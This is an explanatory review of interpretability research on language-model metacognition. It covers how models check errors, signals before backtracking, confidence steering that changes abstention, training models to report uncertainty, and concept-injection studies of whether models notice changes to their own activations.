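A model can also flag an error without working out whether the answer is right. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to word problems and had them judge whether each was valid. A faulty solution might read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." A model got credit only if it judged both the faulty and the error-free version of a solution correctly. Average accuracy ranged from about 60% in the weakest model to 99% in the best.

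The verdicts depended heavily on a few attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of these heads links the digits of the sum to the digits of the final answer, attending strongly between digits that match and weakly between digits that differ. All the results in the experiment lay between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and only the second digits could differ.

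This method fails when the same wrong number appears twice. For solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the four models judged only 3%, 12%, 12% and 41% of pairs correctly. Yet every model completed the sums correctly when it had to produce the result itself.

To confirm the role of the heads, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which the two numbers disagreed. Qwen then caught many more of the errors. But the researchers had multiplied the new patterns by 3.1, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict but exaggerates their normal influence.

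The proposed explanation for the failure is that the check happens before the correct result is available. The consistency heads sit in layers 12 and 13 of Qwen's 28 layers, but probes could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Copying an activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum into layer 1 at the second digit improved accuracy on repeated errors by around 81% (apparently percentage points). Phi-3-Mini fits the explanation too. It was the only model in which probes could read the correct sum well in the middle layers, and it was the best at catching repeated errors.

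These are small models adding single digits, and they did not write the solutions. Gemma's trivia verdicts can't come from the same kind of matching, because the answer appears only once in the prompt. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers also predicted those verdicts poorly (AUROC 0.564).

A model can avoid the timing problem by writing out its working. Once it has written "13", the number enters the network again at the first layer, and every later check can use it.

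### Signals before a model backtracks

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often break off with "Wait" or "But" to recheck a step or try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to act on a signal like the one at the post-answer token whenever they reach an intermediate answer.

However, most rechecking corrects nothing. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected solutions from three models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They marked every sentence in which a model reached an answer and could have stopped. Solutions contained about eight such sentences on average, but around 87% of solutions contained only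 one distinct answer.

To test whether confidence influences a model's choice to stop or recheck, Cheng and colleagues inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after these answer sentences and recorded the model's rating. They built a direction from 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence cases. They steered along it at the end of an answer sentence, without the inserted words, and measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar. Adding the direction lowered this probability by 0.22 in Olmo and Qwen and by 0.34 in the DeepSeek-trained model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42.

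Cheng and colleagues built another direction from the difference between final answers and earlier ones. It influenced backtracking about as strongly as the confidence direction but hardly changed stated confidence. Steering up and down along it moved the confidence rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points in total, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. These results fit the idea that confidence feeds into the decision to stop, while the other direction acts closer to the choice of words. In Olmo, the other direction directly promotes the marker that ends the reasoning.

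Steering alone doesn't show that the models normally use the confidence direction, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In unsteered text, the correlation between an activation's position along the direction and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but 0.00 in the DeepSeek-trained model. The models also stopped for reasons other than confidence, sometimes giving up with a remark about how long they had already spent.

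Other signals appear several words before a model backtracks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o to mark where the model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. They then averaged the layer 10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each of these points and subtracted the overall average. Steering with the resulting direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

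The same procedure worked with activations from the original Llama model as it read the same solutions. The two directions were similar (cosine 0.74) and had about the same effect on the reasoning model, but neither made Llama backtrack. The further training therefore seems to have linked a representation already present in Llama to a new behaviour, much as chat training linked unfamiliar names to refusal.

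It is unclear what this representation stands for. It doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", and it is present in much ordinary text. Ward and colleagues found that the model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present. They suspect it is one of several triggers of backtracking.

A signal that precedes backtracking does not necessarily mean the model has detected an error, so some researchers test detection by planting errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models and let them continue. On grade-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek R1 family explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Yet in 55–78% of cases, they gave the right final answer after their reasoning had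 ended in a wrong result.

The models rarely corrected their own mistakes in this way. When the smallest R1 model reached a wrong result in its reasoning without interference, its final answer was right only about one time in nine. A planted error conflicts with what the model would have computed, but the model's own mistake comes from the same knowledge it would use to check the result.

Phan and colleagues also averaged activations during the final answer, separately for faulty and sound reasoning, and took the difference. On problems with planted errors, steering Qwen3-4B with this difference raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to just above 50%. The gains on ordinary problems were mostly small.

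A model's activations can also contain information about an error that the model does not correct. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes in five models detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but could not predict whether the error would reach the final answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the text. Steering away from the probe's error direction improved accuracy by at most four points. As with the probes for expected success, the model may not use a direction that predicts failure, and a model that detects a mistake still has to find the right answer.

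## Changing confidence to change behaviour

A model that doubts its answer can withhold it, even if it can't find a better one. If the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, raising or lowering that confidence should change how often it abstains. Using confidence this way would be control in Nelson and Narens's sense. Kumaran and colleagues tested this prediction in a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

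### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The researchers took hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each one four answer options. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were the right name, two wrong names and "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, four models had to pick one of four options on 1,000 questions. Their confidence was the output probability of the option they picked, rescaled as described earlier. Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

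Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention in Phase 2 from confidence in Phase 1:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D)))

Here C is the model's confidence and D is how easy the question is, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs. The fitted threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. For Gemma 3 27B, β₀ was 2.69, β_C was −5.58 and β_D was −0.84. At the average D of 0.66, β₀ + β_D·D is 2.14, so the threshold is 2.14 / 5.58, or about 38%. At this D, the curve predicts that Gemma abstains 74% of the time at 20% confidence and 9% of the time at 80% confidence.

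| Model | Accuracy when it must answer | Share abstained | Accuracy on the rest | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

The accuracies on the remaining questions are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. For Qwen and Gemma, the paper's text gives slightly higher accuracies than those counts imply.

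Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only about five points, even though it withheld more than half of its answers. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, about 60% of the ones it withheld would have been right.

The fitted thresholds are also less exact than they look. With confidence as the only predictor, the paper's coefficients for GPT-4o give a threshold of 56% rather than 77%.

Confidence still predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large. Stated confidence, collected in a separate prompt, improved the prediction further in all four models, although it was again less sensitive than output probability (AUROC of 0.53–0.60 against 0.63–0.75).

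### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstaining

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations. They built their steering direction from Phase 2 prompts, in which abstaining was an option. For each question, they calculated a margin

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

where C₁ to C₄ are the rescaled probabilities of the four answers and C₅ is that of abstaining. As in their study of stated confidence, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. From the 75 questions with the largest margins and the 75 with the smallest, they chose 25 each, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular option number.

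In the confident group, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and abstaining had 12%. In the unconfident group, the averages were 29% and 27%. The steering direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers added or subtracted this direction on 500 new questions, scaled to at most 6% of the activation's length.

Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30–40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects.

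As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from a low of 33.5% to a high of 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Right answers rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50%. About half of the additional answers were right, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence or the rule by which Gemma turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. The two steps were the change in m and the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

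Each unit of steering strength raised m by about 0.11, and a higher m made abstention less likely. On the logistic scale of the fitted curve, the product of these two effects is −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The change of rule accounted for 26%, and a further −0.32 came from neither. Effects on this scale are not additive, so the three parts sum to more than the total and the 67% is not a share in the ordinary sense.

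A more serious problem is that m already determines the outcome. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when option 5 is more probable than every answer, which is when m is negative. Without steering, the average m was 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12. Two units of steering towards low confidence lower it by about 0.21, to −0.09, so on average option 5 becomes more probable than the top answer. Steering could only change whether Gemma abstained by changing the sign of m, whether it made the answers seem less likely to be right or just made option 5 more attractive.

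The researchers also found that confidence in abstaining fell as confidence in the best answer rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This correlation also arises partly because the five probabilities must add up to 1.

### Instructed thresholds

Phase 4 left the activations alone and changed the rule instead. The prompt told each model to silently rate the chance that its answer was right, from 0 to 100, and to answer only if the rating was above a threshold T. The researchers ran all 1,000 questions with T at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. From a fitted curve, they calculated the T at which a model with a given Phase 1 confidence abstains half the time:

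T₅₀ = scale · C + shift

A model whose confidence matched its accuracy and which followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. DeepSeek came close, with 1.05 and −8.5. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence, its T₅₀ (the threshold at which it abstained half the time) was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46. The instruction allowed it to answer at that threshold, since its confidence was 34 points higher. Gemma had a scale of 0.66 and a shift of 1.0, which gives a T₅₀ of about 54 at the same confidence. These calculations leave out a small adjustment for difficulty.

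Confidence helped explain abstentions much more in GPT-4o than in Gemma. Adding confidence to a statistical model that included only T raised pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much the model explains, from 0.11 to 0.24 for GPT-4o and from 0.34 to 0.37 for Gemma. Gemma had barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at T = 100. Gemma's results therefore show how it can respond to a suitable prompt rather than how it usually treats such instructions.

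### What the steering direction stands for

The steering direction in Phase 3 came from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode the choice to abstain. The two groups of questions differed both in Gemma's confidence in its answer and in the probability it gave to option 5. Subtracting the direction could therefore make Gemma more likely to pick that option without making it less sure of its answer.

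Kumaran and colleagues defend using Phase 2 activations by arguing that a steering direction should come from the context in which researchers apply it. Confidence feeds into a decision to abstain only in Phase 2, so they argue that researchers can be sure of steering the confidence that the model uses only in that phase. This is a good reason to expect the steering to work, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Using only questions that Gemma answered gives some protection against confusing confidence with abstention, because neither group contained an actual abstention. But Gemma had come close to abstaining in the unconfident group.

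One of Kumaran and colleagues' own analyses strengthens the objection. GPT-4o's abstentions in Phase 4 depended separately on the instructed threshold and on its Phase 1 confidence. When they used Phase 4 confidence instead, the threshold added almost nothing. They conclude that Phase 4 confidence already reflected both the instruction and the decision. The confidence they used to build the steering direction also came from a prompt that offered abstention, so it could reflect the decision too.

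Phase 1 provides better evidence, because abstention had not yet come up. Activations at the last token of the Phase 1 prompt predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers removed what stated confidence and output probability could predict. Accounting for the probabilities of all four options lowered the AUROC only to 0.75. So Gemma's activations held information about whether it would abstain before it had the option. But most of that information was not confidence in any form the researchers measured, and they don't identify what it was. A probe for correctness at the same token added nothing to the prediction (AUROC 0.51).

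In his later study of commitment, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 with a direction for stated confidence, taken from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining. This also shifted the model's later decisions to answer or abstain, so the effect doesn't depend on a direction that contains option 5. The effect may still not come from self-assessed accuracy, since this model's activations after the answer reflected the coming decision much more than whether the answer was right. Kumaran attributes both the stated rating and the decision to a shared internal state, which he describes as readiness to commit, and does not claim that the rating causes the decision.

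### Directions that transfer between tasks

If a direction represents uncertainty in general, it should affect more than one kind of behaviour. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (ICML 2026) tested this. The researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that tracked how uncertain the model was between the options of factual multiple-choice questions. They then tried the same directions on other questions, on the model's stated confidence, and on delegation, where the model chooses between answering a question and handing it over.

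The directions transferred to all of these, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated, so they are sufficient to influence delegation. Ablating them had weaker and more selective effects, so the model can apparently delegate without them. Since the researchers defined the directions by uncertainty about the answer, these results are better evidence against the objection than the Phase 3 experiment. But a model can be certain of one option and still be wrong.

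Delegation tasks also make it harder for a model to do well just by sounding modest. In the Delegate Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model first answers 50 questions alongside a simulated teammate and learns how often the teammate is right. It then answers or delegates each new question to maximise the team's score. A model could still delegate any question that looks hard, so the analysis controls for surface cues. With those controls, most models' choices to answer or delegate followed the spread of their answer probabilities more closely than their self-reported confidence did.

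### Moving the ratings

Steering can raise every confidence rating a model gives without improving its self-assessment. Suppose a model rates five answers at 70% and five at 40%, and four of the first group and two of the second are right. ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.05. Of the 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher rating in 12 and the ratings are tied in 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71.

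Suppose steering adds 20 points to every rating, so the groups are at 90% and 60%. ECE triples to 0.15, but AUROC is still 0.71 because the order of the ratings is unchanged. If the model had started at 90% and 60% and steering had subtracted 20 points, calibration would have improved by the same amount, but the ratings would have separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Sensitivity would change only if ratings reached the end of the scale. If the groups started at 95% and 85%, adding 20 points would put both at 100%, and AUROC would fall to 0.5.

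The shift can still change behaviour. If the model answers only when its rating is at least 50%, it gives five answers before steering, of which 80% are right. After steering it gives all ten, of which 60% are right. In Phase 3, Gemma also gave more answers with lower accuracy.

Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. To build the steering direction, they asked the models to rate their confidence without giving a solution, using 11 versions of the prompt. One version told the model that it was extremely uncertain and should rate most problems below 20, while another called it a capable problem solver. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%.

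Because each comparison stays within one question, the direction can't reflect how hard the question is. But the instruction varies, so the direction may encode the tone the prompt asked for, confident or unsure. Steering along it does change the model's confidence ratings. On maths problems, Mistral's average rating was 65% without steering, 99% with a strong positive push and 23% with a strong negative one. Both pushes were 75% as long as the average activation, compared with at most 6% in the abstention study. A direction built from maths problems also moved ratings on trivia, though only by a few points in Qwen.

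Miao and Ungar argue that this direction is separate from the model's information about its accuracy. They base this partly on the nearly perpendicular probe weights, which are weak evidence alone, so they also extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76–80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explained variation, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%.

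This is much better evidence that the two kinds of information are mostly distinct. However, it may only show again that the models rate themselves badly. If a model's ratings hardly follow its accuracy, we would expect probes for ratings and accuracy to use different information.

To connect the two, Miao and Ungar took their accuracy probe's estimate of the model's chance of solving each problem and steered the rating towards it. They had measured the average rating at each steering strength, so they could look up the strength needed for any target. In Llama, for example, a strength of −0.5 gives an average rating of about 29% on maths problems, so a problem with an estimated 29% chance of success would get roughly that push. The rating came from a separate prompt, because steering while the model solved the problem lowered its accuracy. On maths problems, in percentage points, they obtained:

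| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average gap per question before | Average gap per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The gap for each problem is the difference between the model's average rating and how often it solved that problem in 50 attempts. Unlike a uniform shift, this method could improve sensitivity, because it adjusts each problem separately. But Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC, and the models usually failed these problems, so simply lowering every rating would have helped.

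Even if AUROC did rise, the model itself might not be any better at assessing its answers, because an external probe estimates the chance of success and the steering makes the model print that estimate. The result would still be useful to anyone who needs a reliable percentage.

### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Training might instead teach the model to make this connection itself. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, compared the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated with how uncertain it was between the options when it answered directly in a separate run. The two matched better than chance in the pre-trained model, better after instruction training, and better again after fine-tuning for the task.

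Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game also improved the stated ratings, although the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", not percentages. After training, the activations used to produce the rating contained more information about the model's uncertainty in its direct answer. Intervening on the relevant directions changed the ratings but left accuracy mostly unchanged. The researchers conclude that training routes an existing uncertainty signal into the model's reports and decisions.

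This study targeted the model's uncertainty, though, not its accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They call a model's confidence faithful if it matches its output consistency, meaning how often its answers agree when it answers the same question repeatedly. On this measure, a model that names the same wrong city ten times out of ten should state 100% confidence.

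Their training rewards stated confidence that is close to this consistency, along with correct answers and ordinary calibration. The model also has to predict how faithful its ratings are. When an answer's ratings are more faithful than average, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual value is 0.4, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. Liu and colleagues report that this method improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while preserving task accuracy.

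Studies disagree on how far such gains spread. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) trained models to distinguish what they know from what they don't, and measured the result with a form of d′. It found improvements in a range of settings outside the training. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to rate their confidence in one answer or to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Each kind of training improved calibration and sensitivity on its own task, but the gains did not carry over to the other. A general improvement in self-assessment should help with both, since a model that can rate two questions accurately can also compare them.

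### Testing whether self-assessment improved

An edit can improve self-assessment only if it changes which answers get high confidence. In the example of ten answers, suppose an edit swaps the ratings of the one wrong answer at 70% and one of the right answers at 40%. All five answers at 70% are now right, and only one of the five at 40% is. AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.92. ECE gets worse, from 0.05 to 0.25, because the model is now underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second. Rescaling the ratings afterwards can correct this.

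AUROC also depends on how much a model knows, so the comparison is only fair if the answers stay the same. Researchers can have the model rate the same set of its earlier answers with and without the edit. They should also check that the edit doesn't raise the model's accuracy when it has to answer every question. If accuracy does rise, the edit may have given the model better access to the facts, which would also help it judge its earlier answers.

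To tell a change in willingness to answer from a change in how well the ratings rank answers, researchers should compare accuracy with the same number of questions answered. After the swap, the five highest-rated answers are all correct, compared with four of the five before it. Adding 20 points to every rating makes the model answer more questions, but the five highest-rated answers stay the same. The two extremes in Phase 3 of the abstention study can't be compared this way, because Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions in one and 93% in the other.

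The model might also become better at recognising questions that are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two similar models would help to test this. After the edit, a model should be less confident on questions that it gets wrong and the other model gets right, not just on questions that both get wrong. If the edit also changes ratings, comparisons between questions and delegation in the right direction, without training on each one, it is unlikely to have changed only how the model phrases its confidence.

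## Whether a model notices changes to its own activations

A model's stated confidence is hard to check as a self-report because researchers have no independent record of how confident the model was. They can avoid this problem by putting a known state into the network and then asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method he calls concept injection. He steered a model with the direction for a concept, such as bread, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could tell whether the answer was right.

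### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey obtained a direction by giving the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recording the activation just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. In the test, he told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. The model had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. The steering started just before the question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

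A model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread whether or not it notices the steering. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has written an out-of-place word could work out from its own text that something was wrong. In one answer that failed, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its typical "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

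Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injected thought in 100 sham trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. In most failures, the model denied detecting anything, though its answer sometimes contained a trace of the concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced garbled text or answers entirely about the concept.

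The injection might simply make the model more likely to talk about bread, and reporting an injected thought would then be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing had to talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 could now mention bread without reporting an injection, but it still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials.

The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but only two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. Random directions had to be four times as long as the concept directions usually injected before the model reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

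### Noticing and naming

Lindsey's 20% figure measures two abilities together, noticing that something has changed and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured them separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They injected the concepts at many layers and averaged the results over several injection strengths.

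Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept on at most 13.9%. The two peaks came from different layers, 30 and 70. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%, both at layer 30. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 sham trials and Llama 50. The rates leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often cause, so they overstate how often an injection leads to a clear report. Lindsey's 20% should be compared with Qwen's 13.9%, since his criterion also required the model to name the right concept.

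When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word, because Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "flour" for "bread".

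In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have already answered the instructions with the injected concept's name, such as "Bread." At every layer, this helped the model name the concept more than it helped the model notice the injection. In Qwen, naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while the largest gain in noticing was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Part of the gain in naming could come from the model reading the odd word in the prompt and guessing it.

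In the second, they stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at layers 50–90. In the third, they looked at when the concept first appeared in the answer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in. Right ones appeared about 15 words in with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words in at layer 35. This suggests that the model's claim to have noticed something is fixed early, while the right name often emerges because the steering keeps pushing its words towards the concept. Naming the concept correctly is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it seems.

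### A circuit that answers "No" by default

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a team that included Lindsey, traces how Gemma 3 27B, the model also used in the post-answer token experiments, detects changes to its own activations. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. Gemma reported an injection on about 39% of these trials and on none of the trials without one.

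They first replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Doing this to whole attention layers had little effect. Doing it to the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect of any MLP, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then scored each transcoder feature by how strongly it pushes the answer towards "Yes" over "No":

score = f · (d · (u_Yes − u_No))

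Here f is how active the feature is, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_Yes and u_No are the unembedding directions for "Yes" and "No". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores, which promote "No", as candidate gates. The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active without an injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept's direction.

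To test the gates, the researchers changed their activity with

change to the MLP output = (T − f) · d

where T is the target value. They call one of these changes ablation, but they set T to the gate's value in a run without an injection, not to zero. Suppose a gate has an activity of 100 normally and 20 during an injection. Ordinary zero-ablation would remove the remaining 20 and push the answer further towards "Yes". Their ablation restores the value of 100, which adds 80 · d and pushes the answer towards "No".

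Restoring the gates in this way during injections lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving the gates their injection values in runs without an injection made Gemma report one on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either experiment. Gemma thus appears to report an injection because something switches off a default "No". This resembles the refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognising a name suppresses a default refusal.

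The researchers had picked the gates for promoting "No", so it isn't surprising that restoring them produces more denials. The injection's lowering of their activity is more informative. The researchers attribute this to "evidence carriers", features in earlier layers that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the gates. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

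There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and resetting only the top-ranked ones hardly changed the detection rate. Resetting all of them roughly doubled the top gate's activity during an injection, but that comes close to undoing the injection. Resetting only the top 5% is a more informative test, and it still raised the gate's activity substantially, while resetting features with weak links to the gate had little effect. The top gate still explains little about which concepts Gemma notices, since its activity's correlation with detection is only −0.23.

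Naming the concept depends much less on the gates than noticing the injection does. The researchers started Gemma's answer with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so that it only had to supply the concept. Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% with the gates restored. Like Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, this suggests that noticing and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms.

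### Preference training

Gemma's base model, before any chat training, reported injections on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so it could not tell them apart. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a public copy from each stage of training, this changed during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The model had many false alarms after the previous stage, which taught it to imitate good responses. With DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still reported some of the injections.

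They also trained copies of the model in different ways, mostly starting from the stage before DPO:

| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred responses only | −13.5 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, since every type of training data gave the model some ability to tell the trials apart. The contrast between a better and a worse response seems to matter most.

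A model at −13.5 reports an injection less often when there is one than when there isn't. A simple possible explanation for the negative values, which the researchers don't discuss, is that an injection weakens whatever answer the model would otherwise give. This would lower the rate of "Yes" in a model inclined to say yes and raise it in a model that DPO has taught to say no, producing the signs in the table without any self-monitoring. If this is right, an injection should also change the model's answers to unrelated questions, which other experiments have tested.

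Chat training may also hide a model's ability to notice changes to its own activations. When the researchers removed the direction that controls Gemma's refusals and injected at half the usual strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

In another experiment they trained a single vector and added it to the activations on every run. On concepts left out of the training, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. The vector is the same on every run, so it can't carry information about whether there was an injection. That information must come from the rest of the network, and the vector makes Gemma more likely to report it.

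### A general push towards "Yes"

An injection could make a model say "Yes" to almost any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing how far an injection shifts the model towards "Yes" on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions whose answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The general shift towards "Yes" explained the whole rise on the question about injected thoughts, so the model's apparent detection of injections is not evidence of self-monitoring.

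Larger models did better in such tests. Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions to which it normally says no. This also counts against the idea that an injection merely weakens the default answer. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias toward yes in their models, but they found one that depended on the framing. When they kept the description of the experiment but changed the question, Qwen with strong injections at layer 30 reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

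Lederman and Mahowald also asked the steered model whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes as often as it did to the question about itself, so its reports at those layers are weak evidence of self-monitoring. They therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. There, the models always answered yes more often to the question about themselves than to any control question, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect injections.

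Researchers can avoid the problem by asking where the injection was instead of whether there was one, because a push towards "Yes" can't favour one position over another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept at one of ten positions and asks the model to identify which. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the position labels were shuffled. When the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position and injected nothing, accuracy stayed low, so the models were not just finding an odd word. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a similar design with OLMo 3 32B, injecting into every word of one sentence in a numbered list.

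### Unusual input mistaken for an injection

A model that passes these tests might only be registering that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials were those with an injection, so a model that detected anything unusual would give the same answers as one that detected changes to its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with a strange prompt and no change to the activations. In these trials, text placed before the description of the experiment told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, couldn't stop thinking about it and had to work it into every answer.

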